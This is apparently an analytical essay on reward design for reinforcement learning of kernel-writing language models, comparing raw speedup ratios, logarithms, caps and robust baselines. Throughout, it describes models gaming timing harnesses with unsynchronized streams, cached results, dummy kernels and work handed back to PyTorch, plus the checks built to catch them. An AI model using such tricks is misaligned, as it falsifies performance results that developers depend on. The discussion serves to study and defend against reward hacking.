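Under GRPO, an extreme reward would probably not trigger gradient clipping. *Learning on the Job* (2025) notes that when GRPO trains on fresh samples, the size of its gradient is closely tied to the advantages. The squares of those advantages sum to 8 in every group, with or without an exploit. Engineers watching the gradient norm for spikes would therefore see little sign of a 100× reward, unless the exploit's tokens were improbable enough to have unusually large gradients.

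Adam, the optimizer that Schulman and colleagues favour for PPO, adjusts the step for each weight separately. It keeps running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient, and it moves the weight by the learning rate times the first average divided by the square root of the second. If every batch contained outliers and gradients were always 24 times larger, Adam would cancel the factor of 24 but would not reduce the exploits' share of each update.

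Adam absorbs little of an isolated spike, however, because its running averages respond gradually. For example, a weight might have gradients that are normally about 1 in size and average out to zero. With the usual decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, a single gradient of 24 moves that weight by about 1.9 learning rates at once, and by about 19 in total as the running average carries the rest into later steps. An ordinary gradient of 1 contributes about 1 in total, so the spike has about 19 times the effect of an ordinary gradient instead of 24 times, a reduction of only a fifth.

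Adam protects better against larger spikes, but they slow later learning. A gradient spike of any size can move a weight by only about 3.2 times the learning rate in one step and 32 times in total. If the exploit measured 1,000×, like the cached kernels that some coding agents have produced, the batch gradient would be about 240 times its usual length. Adam's average of squared gradients would then rise enough to make later steps for that weight seven to eight times smaller. That average takes thousands of steps to recover fully, and Dai and colleagues' whole run lasted 150. Clipping the gradient norm before the Adam update avoids this slowdown, but the clean tasks in that batch still lose most of their influence.

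## The case for keeping the raw ratio and fixing the measurement

The damage in the eight-kernel example began when the harness reported a 100× speedup for a kernel that was not 100× faster. The most direct remedy is to fix the measurement and leave the reward formula unchanged.

### Why a large speedup might deserve a large reward

A 64× speedup lets the same hardware do 64 times as much of that work in a day, and 32 times as much as a 2× speedup would. This gain in throughput is what matters to someone with more work than their machines can handle. Any reward that shrinks large values understates the difference between large and small speedups. With a cap at 3×, the 64× diagonal-matrix program would score no better than a well-tuned multiplication that reached 3×, so the update would not favor the algebraic insight.

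The argument is weaker for a fixed workload. If a job needs the kernel for an hour a day, a 2× kernel saves 30 minutes and a 64× kernel saves 59, so the second is worth about twice as much as the first. Whether the ratio measures what users want therefore depends on whether they would use the freed time to run more work.

The case is stronger when the outlier is a false value. Suppose the team repairs the timer in the eight-kernel example, and the exploit turns out to run at 1.2×. The group is then the same as the clean group, and the gap in GRPO advantage between the 1.6× and 0.8× kernels goes from 0.024 back to 3.27. If a check instead catches the exploit and scores it zero, the gap is 1.78 and the exploit's advantage is −2.22, so the update makes the exploit less likely. A cap at 3× would leave the exploit with the highest reward in the group and an advantage of +2.46.

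### Few systems use the ratio in its pure form

*Kevin* comes closest. An incorrect kernel scores zero, and a correct one with speedup $s$ scores

$$r = 0.3 + s,$$

with no upper limit. The team chose the 0.3 after small trials. With a bonus of 1, the model concentrated on correctness and explored speed less, and its reward levelled off and eventually fell. With no bonus, the reward levelled off too.

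In single-attempt training, GRPO compared 16 kernels per task. For the final run, the model wrote 16 sequences of four attempts each and saw the test results after every attempt. An attempt's reward included the scores of later attempts in its sequence, discounted by a factor of 0.4 per step. A false 100× speedup on the fourth attempt would therefore add 40 to the reward of the third, 16 to the second and 6.4 to the first, even if their own speedups were real. GRPO also normalized all 64 rewards for a task together, which raised the maximum advantage of any one attempt from 3.87 to 7.94.

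The team tested the model on 100 tasks that it had not trained on. The share of tasks with a correct kernel rose from 56% for the base model, QwQ-32B, to 82%, and the mean speedup rose from 0.53× to 1.10×. These figures are based on the best of 128 kernels per task (16 sequences of eight attempts), with a task counted as 0× if no kernel was correct. For an average sequence, correctness rose from 11% to 46% and the mean speedup from 0.08× to 0.40×.

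These are large gains, but they don't show that the raw ratio was the right choice, because the team never compared it with another form of the speedup term. Training may also have produced few genuinely extreme speedups, since even with 128 kernels to choose from, the trained model reached a 1.5× speedup on only 20% of the test tasks.

The team had also fixed the harness to run each new kernel before the reference, so that the kernel could not read the correct answer from leftover memory. The harness also enlarged inputs that were too small to time well. Kernels that called PyTorch's ready-made operations, or fell back on them when their own code failed, got a reward of zero.

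Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DR. KERNEL*, train models to write kernels in Triton, a Python-like language for GPU programming. Their reward for a correct kernel has three terms:

$$r = 1 + \min(s,\,3) + \frac{T_{\text{generated}}}{T_{\text{total}}}.$$

The system caps the speedup it rewards at 3×, so it does not use the raw ratio. Liu and colleagues chose the cap because rare timing artifacts would otherwise produce excessive rewards and because current models seldom exceed 3× on these tasks.

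The last term is the share of total GPU time spent in kernels that the model wrote. It targets what the paper calls lazy optimization, where the model rewrites a trivial step and leaves the expensive ones to PyTorch. In one such program, the model's kernel took up 0.014% of the GPU time, compared with 86.15% in a program that fused most of the steps. Adding this term and a filter that discards low-share samples substantially raised the proportion of kernels that reached a 1.2× speedup.

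The extra term can rank a slower kernel above a faster one. Liu and colleagues argue that speedup still dominates because the time share cannot exceed 1, but most speedups are also near 1. A kernel that does 90% of the work at half the reference's speed scores 2.4, while a lazy one that matches the reference's speed scores about 2.0.

*daVinci-kernel* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three terms, but its formula doesn't cap the speedup. The researchers say their training setup follows Dr. Kernel's, so they may have kept the cap and left it out of the formula. *TritonRL* (Woo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) caps the speedup at 2× to keep extreme values from destabilizing training.

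| System | Limit on the speedup term | How it computes advantages |
|---|---|---|
| *Kevin* | None | Group mean, divided by standard deviation |
| CUDA-L1 (Li and colleagues) | None on the measured speedup | Group mean, divided by standard deviation |
| Dr. Kernel (Liu and colleagues) | 3× | Leave-one-out baseline |
| daVinci-kernel (Fu and colleagues) | None stated | Leave-one-out baseline |
| TritonRL (Woo and colleagues) | 2× | Group mean, no division |

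Kevin and CUDA-L1 both divide by the standard deviation, so neither gives a lone 64× kernel much more credit than a 10× one. Rewarding a real 64× speedup in proportion to its size would require an uncapped ratio and either a leave-one-out baseline or a critic. Of these five systems, only daVinci-kernel might have that combination.

### CUDA-L1's timing protocol

Li and colleagues describe the most elaborate timing procedure of the five. They found that repeated timings of the same program varied a lot and that this noise made training unstable. Their harness works as follows:

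1. It reserves a whole GPU for each evaluation. On shared GPUs the timings varied much more, even when the other jobs seemed to use little of the processor.
2. It runs the reference and the new program in pairs and randomizes the order in each round, because the program that runs second benefits from a warmed-up cache.
3. It repeats this for 30 minutes, which gives between tens of thousands and a million rounds, depending on the kernel.
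4. It sorts the measured speedups into seven buckets, averages each bucket, and discards the evaluation if the variance between the averages exceeds 0.005.
5. It takes the median of the seven averages as the reward.
6. It rounds to two decimal places in the direction of 1, so that 1.118 becomes 1.11 and 0.992 becomes 1.00.
7. If the speedup is above 3×, or more than twice the previous best, it repeats the measurement on another GPU of the same type. It accepts the result only if the two differ by less than 10%.

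The median protects against a disturbance that affects a few buckets. If six buckets each average 1.4× and the seventh averages 9×, the mean is about 2.5× but the median is still 1.4×. However, this protocol's variance limit would already have rejected that evaluation. In any evaluation that passes the limit of 0.005, the mean and median differ by at most about 0.07, because they can never be more than one standard deviation apart.

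That limit is absolute, so it is far stricter for large speedups. A standard deviation of 0.07 is 5% of a 1.4× speedup but only 0.1% of a 64× one. Read literally, the rule would reject a genuine 64× kernel whose seven averages varied by 1%. Re-testing is less strict with large values. A real 64× speedup should pass easily, while a random error passes only if it recurs on the second GPU at nearly the same size.

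Thirty minutes per kernel is also slow. Kevin's final run produced 512 kernels per training step (eight tasks, 16 sequences, four attempts) on eight GPUs. If all of them were correct and needed timing, this protocol would take 32 hours per step, or 53 days for the run's 40 steps. TritonRL times each program over only ten runs. A team with a fixed budget has to choose between measuring each kernel well and training on more of them, whereas capping the reward adds no measurement time.

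### Precise timing of the wrong thing

An earlier version of Li and colleagues' paper already describes this protocol, including the re-test. It reported a mean speedup of 17.7× and a maximum of 449× on KernelBench, compared with 3.12× and 120× in the corrected version. The median changed much less, from 1.81× to 1.42×. The inflated mean matches the apparent 18× speedup that the team later traced to extra streams.

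The protocol could not have caught this, because every step is designed to reduce random error. A timer that stops too early does so in every round, so a million rounds give a very precise false speedup, and testing on a second GPU reproduces it. In the earlier version, the same programs had average speedups between 13.9× and 19.0× on six types of GPU, which the paper presented as evidence that the optimizations carried over to other hardware.

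To deal with exploits, the team had to change what the harness measured and inspected. The corrected timer synchronizes the streams, so it records the finishing time only after all their work is done. Output checks prevent lazy evaluation. The prompt now forbids caching results and changing the task's sizes. A program must also match the reference on 1,000 random inputs, because the team found that the five used in previous work were too few.

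The last safeguard doesn't require knowing the exploit in advance. When a program's reward jumps sharply, a separate language model examines the code, compares it against a database of past exploits, and judges whether the speedup is legitimate. This adds information that timing can't provide about the programs that would distort an update most.

### Checking which code ran

Liu and colleagues check each program as it runs by recording every Triton kernel it launches. A program that launches none counts as incorrect. They also run each program in both PyTorch's training and evaluation modes, because some programs skipped the real computation in one of them.

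An 8-billion-parameter model trained with this check switched off and the other settings unchanged stopped improving after about 50 steps, well before the model trained with the check. The standard reward's 3× cap still applied, so this is good evidence that a cap cannot replace a correct measurement. In a larger model trained with the check on, the proportion of exploits on KernelBench's Level 2 fell from about 20% to about 3%, though these figures include only exploits that the check can detect.

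Woo and colleagues put several checks in sequence, and a program that fails any of them gets no reward:

- A rule-based check confirms that the code contains a function marked as a Triton kernel.
- Another looks for an actual call to that kernel and flags code that leaves the main work to PyTorch.
- A large language model judges whether the kernel does what the task requires. This is meant to catch dummy kernels, such as one that only copies data while PyTorch multiplies the matrices.
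- The harness compiles the program and compares its outputs with the reference on five random inputs.

Several models were scored with and without the checks on the kernel's function, with ten attempts allowed per task. Without the checks, AutoTriton, an earlier model trained with a correctness reward and a simpler syntax check, appeared to solve 87% of Level 1 tasks and 94% of Level 2 tasks. With them, it solved 57% and 1%. Most of the programs that the checks rejected were probably no faster than PyTorch, since PyTorch was doing the work, so a rule about large speedups would not have caught them.

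TritonRL's own score fell only from 81% to 78% on Level 1, but from 77% to 23% on Level 2, which means that on Level 2 tasks the model often still handed the work to PyTorch. These results don't support Woo and colleagues' broad conclusion that their model learned to write real kernels without shortcuts. The model had trained only on single operations, but training on an even mix of Level 1 and Level 2 tasks did no better, at 22%. Withholding reward from shortcuts is not enough if the model rarely produces a genuine solution that training could reinforce.

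### Finding exploits before the model does

Li and colleagues themselves raise the main objection to relying on measurement when they write that these problems "cannot be anticipated prior to training and are only discovered during the training process." A team can write a check to detect an exploit only after someone has seen it. Until then, the model receives the full reward for the exploit, and a raw ratio puts no upper limit on that reward.

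A supporter of the raw ratio can reply that nobody needs to anticipate every exploit, because extreme values are rare and easy to spot. Kevin's final run produced about 20,000 kernels. If one in a hundred had measured above 10×, that would be about 200 programs, or five per training step, which one engineer could read. The engineer could then write an automatic check for each new exploit. This audit would miss exploits with modest speedups, but those don't dominate updates in the same way.

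I think this reply is right about the early stage of an exploit, when auditing is cheap.

But extreme values stay rare only until the model learns to produce them. If exploits were as common as extra streams were in CUDA-L1's programs (32.8%), a step of 512 kernels would contain about 168 of them. Inspecting any one would then reveal the trick, but many updates would already have reinforced it.

Auditors also have to recognize exploits, and Li and colleagues missed lazy evaluation in CUDA-L1. The paper's earlier version reported a mean speedup on Level 3 of 50.8× against a median of 2.66×. They took this as a sign that their method was especially good at complex computations.

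Sometimes there is no measurement error. Fu and colleagues describe a program for what appears to be the KernelBench task on which CUDA-L1 set its 120× record, where the output is always zero. Their system keeps a library of optimization techniques extracted from successful programs, adding each one only if a fresh run confirms the speedup. One entry is a tip to check for constant settings that make a shortcut possible. Using it, the model skipped the convolution and the normalization and reached a 2× speedup. Fu and colleagues count this as a success, while Lange and colleagues treat the task as compromised. The output is correct and the time saved is real, so a better timer would not settle whether the program deserves its reward.

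CUDA-L1 also supplements its measurement checks by smoothing sharp increases in reward before they reach the update, whether or not the speedup is genuine.

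## The case for shrinking large speedups: logarithms and caps

A team that expects some false speedups to get past every check can still reward speed if it first passes the measured speedup through a function that grows more slowly at high values. A logarithm compresses large speedups, and a cap limits them to a maximum. Both also change what the model learns from real speedups, so the choice affects more than protection against false ones.

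### Why logarithms suit speedups

*Pearl* (Lamouri, Aouadj and colleagues, 2025) uses a logarithm mainly because successive speedups multiply, rather than to handle outliers. It trains a small neural network, not a language model, to choose a sequence of loop transformations for a compiler, such as running a loop in parallel or splitting it into blocks that use the cache better. Each transformation changes the program's speed by some factor $\tau_i$, and the overall speedup is the product of these factors. If the first transformation makes the program 2× faster, the next makes it 3× faster and the last halves its speed, the overall speedup is 3×.

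Reinforcement learning maximizes a sum of rewards, and the sum of those three factors is 5.5, which measures nothing useful. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

$$\log\prod_i \tau_i = \sum_i \log \tau_i.$$

The rewards for the separate steps now add up to the logarithm of the final speedup. (Pearl discounts later rewards, so in practice the match is approximate.)

Raw factors would also reward the network for wasted steps. A transformation that changes nothing has a factor of 1, which would add 1 to the total reward, so the network could raise its score by padding the sequence. Doubling the speed and then undoing the change would add 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. With logarithms, both would add zero.

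Lamouri and colleagues, who train with PPO, add that the logarithm scales down high values that could destabilize training. They use base 4, so a 4× speedup earns 1 and a 120× speedup would earn about 3.5. Changing the base only multiplies all the rewards by a constant, which GRPO divides out. The base matters when the speed reward is added to another reward, such as a bonus for correctness.

A language model that writes a whole program at once gets one reward, so rewards that add up across steps matter less. But the speedups from optimizations within the program still multiply together, as Li and colleagues observed in CUDA-L1's kernels. If the reward is the raw speedup ratio, a change that makes a kernel 1.5× faster adds 0.5 to the reward for a kernel that was at 1× and 10 for one that was at 20×. If the reward is the natural logarithm of that ratio, the change adds 0.41 in both cases.

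Logarithms also treat doubling and halving symmetrically. In base 2, a program that is twice as fast gets a reward of +1 and one that is half as fast gets −1, whereas their raw speedups, 2 and 0.5, are unequal distances from 1. This removes the bias from averaging ratios, because balanced timing errors cancel out. Individual rewards are still noisy, so a single lucky timing can still make a program's reward too high.

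There is a further benefit for training in groups. The logarithm splits the speedup into two terms,

$$\log s = \log t_{\text{ref}} - \log t_{\text{new}},$$

and the first is the same for every program in the group if the reference's timing is stable. Subtracting the group mean, or the mean of the other programs, removes it. A reference program that is ten times slower than it should be therefore has no effect on the advantages. With raw speedups and a leave-one-out baseline, it would make every advantage on that task ten times larger. The logarithm thus answers part of the complaint by Dai and colleagues that raw speedup favours easy kernels. A task on which some programs find a huge improvement and others don't will still produce larger advantages than one with little room to improve.

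### The goal becomes the geometric mean

Averaging the logarithms of $n$ speedups gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln s_i = \ln\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} s_i\Big)^{1/n},$$

which is the logarithm of their geometric mean. A model trained on log-speedups therefore learns to raise the geometric mean of its speedups, and a model trained on raw speedups learns to raise the arithmetic mean. These goals can conflict.

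Suppose a model can write a safe kernel that always reaches 1.5×, or attempt a risky design that reaches 20× one time in ten and otherwise matches the reference (1×). The risky design has the higher arithmetic mean, 2.9×, so rewarding the raw speedup would train the model to attempt it. Rewarding the logarithm would train the model to write the safe kernel, because its log-speedup is ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41, while the risky design averages 0.1 × ln 20 ≈ 0.30, equivalent to a geometric mean of 1.35×.

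For a user with a fixed amount of work, the safe kernel is better. If 100 different jobs take an hour each, speeding them all up by 1.5× cuts the total to about 67 hours. The risky design would shorten about ten of them to three minutes each and leave the other 90 unchanged, for a total of 90.5 hours.

The logarithm doesn't measure time saved either. If the chance of a 20× speedup rises to one in five, the risky design's average log-speedup becomes 0.60, well above the safe kernel's 0.41. Yet the 100 jobs would take 81 hours with the risky design and 67 with the safe kernel. Going from 10× to 20× earns as much log reward as going from 1× to 2×, but on a one-hour job it saves three minutes instead of thirty. So the logarithm is a compromise between throughput, which the raw ratio measures, and time saved on a fixed workload.

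All of this assumes that the user takes the first program the model writes. A user who can sample several programs and keep the fastest has more reason to want the risky design.

### Logarithms on the eight-kernel group

In the earlier example, seven legitimate kernels had measured speedups between 0.8× and 1.6×, and a timing exploit had a measured speedup of 100×. The table shows the advantages that GRPO would compute after different transforms of the speedup. Without the exploit, the advantages of the 1.6× and 0.8× kernels would differ by 3.27.

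| Reward | Exploit | 1.6× kernel | 0.8× kernel | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw speedup | +2.65 | −0.36 | −0.39 | 0.024 |
| Logarithm | +2.62 | −0.13 | −0.59 | 0.46 |
| Logarithm, capped at 16× | +2.57 | +0.03 | −0.73 | 0.76 |
| Speedup capped at 3× | +2.46 | +0.34 | −0.87 | 1.21 |
| Speedup capped at 2× | +2.00 | +0.94 | −1.20 | 2.14 |

Taking the logarithm barely changes the exploit's advantage, which stays close to the maximum of 2.65 for a group of eight, but it spreads out the advantages of the honest solutions. These now range from −0.59 to −0.13. The gap between the fastest and slowest honest solutions is 19 times as wide as with the raw ratio, but still only 14% of the gap in a group without an exploit.

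The 1.6× kernel still has a negative advantage, so the update makes it less likely. With logarithms, this happens only when the eighth kernel's speedup exceeds about 20×, compared with 4.8× for raw speedups. A genuine 5× or 10× improvement would therefore no longer make the best of the other kernels less likely.

The logarithm gives much more protection under the leave-one-out baseline, which has no division by the standard deviation to limit an outlier's effect. Replacing raw speedups with their logarithms reduces the weight of the exploit's group in the batch from that of 108 clean groups to that of 5.6.

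The protection weakens as the outlier grows, because a logarithm has no upper limit. Each factor of ten adds 2.3 to the natural logarithm. If the exploit's measured speedup were 1,000× instead of 100×, the gap between the honest kernels under GRPO would fall from 0.46 to 0.31 with the logarithm, and tenfold with the raw ratio.

Raising the speedup $s$ to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 shrinks large speedups less than taking the logarithm does. *DRTriton* (2026), which trains a model to write Triton kernels, tried both $\log s$ and $s^\alpha$ as the speed reward. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the raw ratio, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero, the GRPO advantages approach those of the logarithm. A square root ($\alpha = 0.5$) would leave a gap of 0.13 in the example.

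### What to give a program that fails

Every correct program has a raw speedup above zero, so scoring wrong outputs zero ranks them below all correct ones. If the reward is the logarithm of the speedup, a correct program exactly as fast as the reference scores zero, and slower ones score below zero. A broken kernel that still scored zero would therefore rank above a correct one at 0.8×.

In *Optimizing CUDA like a Human*, Gai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore score failures separately. Their system, KernelPro, gives a correct kernel $\ln s$, a kernel with wrong output −2, and one that crashes or fails to compile −3. They say the difference ensures that an almost correct kernel never dominates a correct one. However, a correct kernel scores below one with wrong output if it runs at less than 0.135× the reference's speed, or about seven times slower, because $\ln s$ is then below −2.

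KernelPro is not evidence about policy-gradient training, because it doesn't train a model. Existing language models write the kernels, and a tree search decides which kernel to improve next. The search scores each kernel by its mean reward plus a bonus for having been tried seldom,

$$\bar r_c + \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_{\text{parent}}}{N_c}},$$

where $N_c$ counts the visits to that kernel and $N_{\text{parent}}$ the visits to the one it came from. For a kernel tried once while its parent was visited 100 times, the bonus is about 3. A raw reward of 100 would swamp it and keep the search on one branch. The logarithm of 100 is 4.6, which leaves the other branches a chance. Gai and colleagues give this as their reason for using it. But an outlier in a tree search wastes effort on one problem, while an outlier in training changes the model's weights for all of them.

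### Where caps stop paying

A cap on the speedup term limits the reward for an outlier of any size. In the example, a cap at 2× (the limit that Woo and colleagues use in TritonRL) gives the exploit an advantage of 2.00 and the 1.6× kernel 0.94. The update now favours the best legitimate kernel and discourages the slow ones, and the contrast between them is about two thirds of that in a clean group. But the exploit still has the highest reward, and a genuine 2× kernel would tie with it.

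Teams can also combine a cap with a logarithm. Mahmud, Ahmed and Jannesari (2026), in *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation*, train a 32-billion-parameter model with GRPO to turn sequential C programs and PyTorch programs into CUDA. For a program that passes every test, the speed reward is

$$r_{\text{speed}} = \mathrm{clip}(\log_2 s,\ -0.5,\ 4).$$

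The speedup reward stops rising at 16× and stops falling at about 0.71×. These limits are meant to stabilize training and keep extreme values from dominating the reward.

*AMDKernelVault* uses a different shape. For a correct kernel at least as fast as its reference, *AMDKernelVault* adds

$$r_{\text{perf}} = \min\big(0.375\,(\log_2 s)^2,\ 1.5\big)$$

to fixed rewards of 0.4 for compiling and 1.0 for correctness. The term reaches its limit at 4×, where $\log_2 s = 2$. The restriction to kernels at least as fast as the reference is essential, because without it the square would give a kernel at 0.25× the same reward as one at 4×.

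This table compares what each formula pays for speed alone.

| Measured speedup | Raw ratio | $\log_2 s$ | Mahmud and colleagues | *AMDKernelVault* | Cap at 3× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 1.2 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 1.2 |
| 2× | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.38 | 2 |
| 4× | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 16× | 16 | 4 | 4 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 64× | 64 | 6 | 4 | 1.5 | 3 |

Squaring the logarithm makes the reward almost flat near 1×, so small timing errors and small real improvements both earn almost nothing there. Between 1× and 4×, the second doubling adds more reward than the first (1.125 versus 0.375). An even chance of 4× or 1× therefore earns 0.75 on average, twice the reward for a certain 2×, whereas a plain logarithm would reward the two equally. *AMDKernelVault*'s formula encourages risk within that range, and it shrinks large speedups only once they pass the cap.

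A capped reward gives the model no reason to go beyond the cap. Two of the examples that *AMDKernelVault* describes in detail, a softmax kernel at 5.18× and a transformer layer at 9.13×, earn the same total reward of 2.9. Four of the five kernels in its summary of such cases finished above 4×. The paper reports that typical speedups in training are well below the cap and that results depend little on the cap's exact value, so these five may be unusually good. But they show that the trained model can reach speedups at which the reward no longer increases.

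A cap does little harm the first time a model finds a breakthrough. If one kernel in a group of eight reaches a genuine 64× speedup and the rest are below 2×, a cap at 2× lowers its GRPO advantage from about 2.65 to 2.00, and the update still strongly reinforces it. The cap does more harm later, once half of the group's kernels reach 64× and the rest reach 2×. All eight then earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the 32-fold difference in speed.

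How soon that happens depends on the reference program. The cap applies to the speedup over that program, so optimized code reaches it sooner if the reference is needlessly slow. In the C-to-CUDA task, the reference is a sequential program on a CPU, which even a plain GPU kernel may beat by a wide margin. Mahmud and colleagues report a geometric mean speedup of 11.02× on their own test programs, with five attempts allowed per task, which is about half a doubling below the 16× cap. Unless the speedups are unusually uniform, a good share of the tasks must exceed the cap.

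Training can continue above the cap because the other parts of the reward still vary. Mahmud and colleagues add a penalty for kernels with unstable running times and a structural score, which a small network computes from code features such as the memory-access pattern. If all 16 programs in a group exceed a 16× speedup, their rewards differ only in these two terms. GRPO then scales those differences up to full-size advantages, as it does with timing noise. The model could learn to write kernels with higher structural scores instead of faster ones.

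The lower limit of −0.5 creates a different problem. A program that compiles but fails some tests gets −2 times the fraction it fails, so failing one test out of five gives −0.4. A correct kernel at 0.71× or below gets −0.5, so before the other terms are added, a slightly wrong kernel can score higher than a slow correct one. Slow correct kernels are not rare at the start of training, since the untrained model's geometric mean speedup on KernelBench was 0.53×. Removing the lower limit would make this worse, because a correct kernel at 0.25× would then score −2, the same as one that fails every test. A larger penalty for any failed test would fix the problem.

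*MusaCoder* (2026), which trains a model to write kernels for graphics processors made by the Chinese company Moore Threads, caps the speedup that counts toward the reward, and its test harness also treats anomalous speedups as failures. Rejecting an exploit is much better than capping its reward, because the update then discourages the exploit instead of rewarding it. But if the rejection threshold were too low, the model would also learn to avoid genuine breakthroughs, whereas a cap that was too low would only fail to reward further progress.

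### CUDA-L1 normalizes twice

CUDA-L1 doesn't set its limit in units of speedup. Li and colleagues first standardize the reward and then clip the result:

$$r_{\text{norm}} = \frac{r-\mu}{\sigma}, \qquad r_{\text{smooth}} = \mathrm{clip}(r_{\text{norm}},\,-1.5,\,1.5).$$

The smoothing is meant to keep the model from over-prioritizing any single high-reward solution, "whether legitimate or not". GRPO then normalizes the smoothed rewards again within the group. Whether the smoothing still has an effect after this second step depends on which rewards are used to compute $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and the paper describes them only as the mean and standard deviation of "the reward distribution".

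If the mean and standard deviation come from the group itself, standardizing the group with the exploit gives the exploit a score of 2.65 and the legitimate kernels scores between −0.39 and −0.36. The clip lowers the exploit's score to 1.5 and leaves the others unchanged. The exploit is still 1.9 above the rest, which is 77 times the gap between the 0.8× and 1.6× kernels.

GRPO's normalization depends only on such relative distances, so it spreads the group back out. The exploit returns to 2.65, and the gap between the two honest kernels grows only from 0.024 to 0.039. The smoothing has almost no effect because the first standardization squeezed the honest kernels together before the clip was applied.

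The clip works much better if $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from a record of ordinary rewards. With the clean group's mean of 1.15 and standard deviation of 0.245, it takes effect at a speedup of 1.52×. The exploit and the 1.6× kernel both get a reward of 1.5, and after GRPO's normalization each has an advantage of 1.30, compared with −1.46 for the 0.8× kernel. That gap of 2.77 is 85% of the gap between the 1.6× and 0.8× kernels in the clean group. The paper doesn't specify where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from, and the formula can be nearly useless or very effective depending on that choice.

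Clipping the final advantages instead would not solve the problem either. A clip at 1.5 would reinforce the exploit less, but the honest kernels' advantages would still differ by only 0.024. To preserve the contrast between them, a transform has to act before an outlier inflates the standard deviation.

Li and colleagues' reason for choosing 1.5, that a 1.5× speedup over PyTorch is already a significant achievement, also doesn't fit the formula. The formula clips standardized scores, where 1.5 means one and a half standard deviations above the mean. That happens to correspond to a speedup of 1.52× in the clean group, but about 63× in the group with the exploit. Across CUDA-L1's 250 finished programs, the 120× record alone means the standard deviation is at least 7.4, so the limit would be above 14×. If the team wanted a limit at 1.5×, it needed to clip the speedup before standardizing it.

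### Bounding each program's credit

Another option is to replace the group's mean with a statistic that resists outliers, such as the median. The median of the eight speedups is 1.15×, so the 1.6× kernel is again above the baseline and the 0.8× kernel below it. But the algorithm still has to divide by some measure of spread. If it uses the clean group's standard deviation, the exploit's advantage is about 404. If it uses the root mean square of the distances from the median, the exploit's advantage is 2.83 and the gap between the two honest kernels is 0.023, which is slightly worse than with the ordinary mean.

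Li, Tian and colleagues, whose method RoVR-GSPO the discussion of GRPO introduced, prove that no choice of divisor avoids this. Let $m$ be any baseline that stays bounded as one reward grows, and let every program's credit be

$$C_i = \frac{R_i - m}{d}$$

with a shared divisor $d$. Their Proposition 2.2 covers both possibilities. If $d$ stays bounded, the outlier's credit grows without limit. If the outlier's credit stays bounded, $d$ must grow at least in proportion to the outlier, and the credit of every other program goes to zero. The only way out is to change the numerator, by bending the distance $R_i - m$ before dividing.

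RoVR does this with the function

$$\chi_\kappa(u) = \frac{u}{\sqrt{1+(u/\kappa)^2}}.$$

For distances much smaller than $\kappa$, the function returns almost exactly $u$, which preserves the differences between ordinary programs. For large distances, it levels off at $\pm\kappa$. The algorithm then divides by the root mean square of the function's outputs, so an outlier can increase the divisor only by a limited amount.

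To compute the baseline, the method splits the group into blocks, finds a center for each block that limits the influence of extreme values, takes the median of those centers, and applies a small correction to make the estimate less noisy. The published guarantee against both a corrupted block and a corrupted value inside a usable block holds only for groups of at least nine samples, so it does not cover a group of eight.

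A plain median is enough to show the effect on the eight kernels. With $\kappa = 1$, the exploit's distance falls from 98.85 to 1.00, while the 1.6× kernel's distance falls only from 0.45 to 0.41. After division, the advantages are +2.37 for the exploit, +0.97 for the 1.6× kernel and −0.78 for the 0.8× kernel. The gap between the 1.6× and 0.8× kernels is 1.76, or 54% of the gap in the clean group. A larger exploit would hardly change these numbers, because its distance is already at the limit.

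Li, Tian and colleagues found a similar figure in a stress test, although they used a reward model's scores for mathematics answers, not speedups. At the largest shift, 16 standard deviations, replacing only the mean with the robust baseline kept 0.035 of the contrast among the untouched answers, no better than ordinary GRPO. Adding the bounded credit raised this to 0.520. The same combination kept 0.529 at a shift of 4 standard deviations, so quadrupling the shift lowered the figure by only 0.009.

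The training results are less striking. When Li, Tian and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on scores from the same reward model, changing only the reward side raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.00 percentage point. Accuracy fell slightly on one benchmark and didn't change on another. Two thirds of the average gain came from a 30-question exam, where the improvement amounts to one more correct answer per run. The full method raised the average by 3.97 points, but it also changes how the algorithm combines the token probabilities. These runs had no added outliers, so they provide little evidence of how the method would perform with 100× rewards.

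For speedups, the bounded credit would act as a soft cap that moves with the group. Two genuine kernels at 10× and 64× would get almost the same credit in a group centered on 1.15×, so at first it has the same weakness as a fixed cap. Once most kernels for that task reach 10×, the center moves there, and the model can learn that 11× is better than 10×, whereas a fixed cap at 4× would give both the same reward. The width $\kappa$ still needs to be chosen carefully, because a difference of 1× is large among kernels near 1× and small among kernels near 50×. Applying the method to log-speedups would make the width proportional to the speedup.

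A center computed from the group also shifts when an exploit spreads through the group. If five of the eight kernels in the example used the 100× exploit, the median would be 100×. The other three would fall so far below it that they would all receive the minimum credit, and a 0.8× kernel would again get the same credit as a 1.6× kernel.

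## The case for rewarding rank or thresholds instead of size

Caps and logarithms shrink the reward for large speedups, but they still reward a 2× speedup equally on every task, even though 2× is remarkable on some tasks and poor on others. PyTorch's dense matrix multiplication calls code that specialists have tuned for years, so a kernel that beats it by 10% may be excellent. On KernelBench's diagonal-matrix task, where 64× is possible, a 2× kernel still lacks the main optimization.

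Researchers who reward rank or thresholds argue that the size of a speedup depends more on the task than on the program. Dai and colleagues object that raw speedup favors easy kernels and call it an unreliable proxy for code quality. *RLPF* (Jing, Cui and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about ordinary programs in languages such as C++, Java and Python, where saving a second on one problem may mean less than saving a millisecond on another.

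Rewarding rank or thresholds matters most when the training algorithm preserves the scale of rewards. Suppose a model writes two kernels for each of two tasks, with speedups of 0.9× and 1.1× on the first and 20× and 60× on the second. If the algorithm only subtracts the group mean, the advantages are ±0.1 on the first task and ±20 on the second, so the second task counts 200 times as much. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which would make the advantages ±1 on both tasks, but this lets one outlier shrink the differences among the other advantages in its group. Ranks and thresholds put the tasks on a common scale before the algorithm computes advantages, so they also suit PPO and methods that skip the division.

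### Thresholds set by PyTorch

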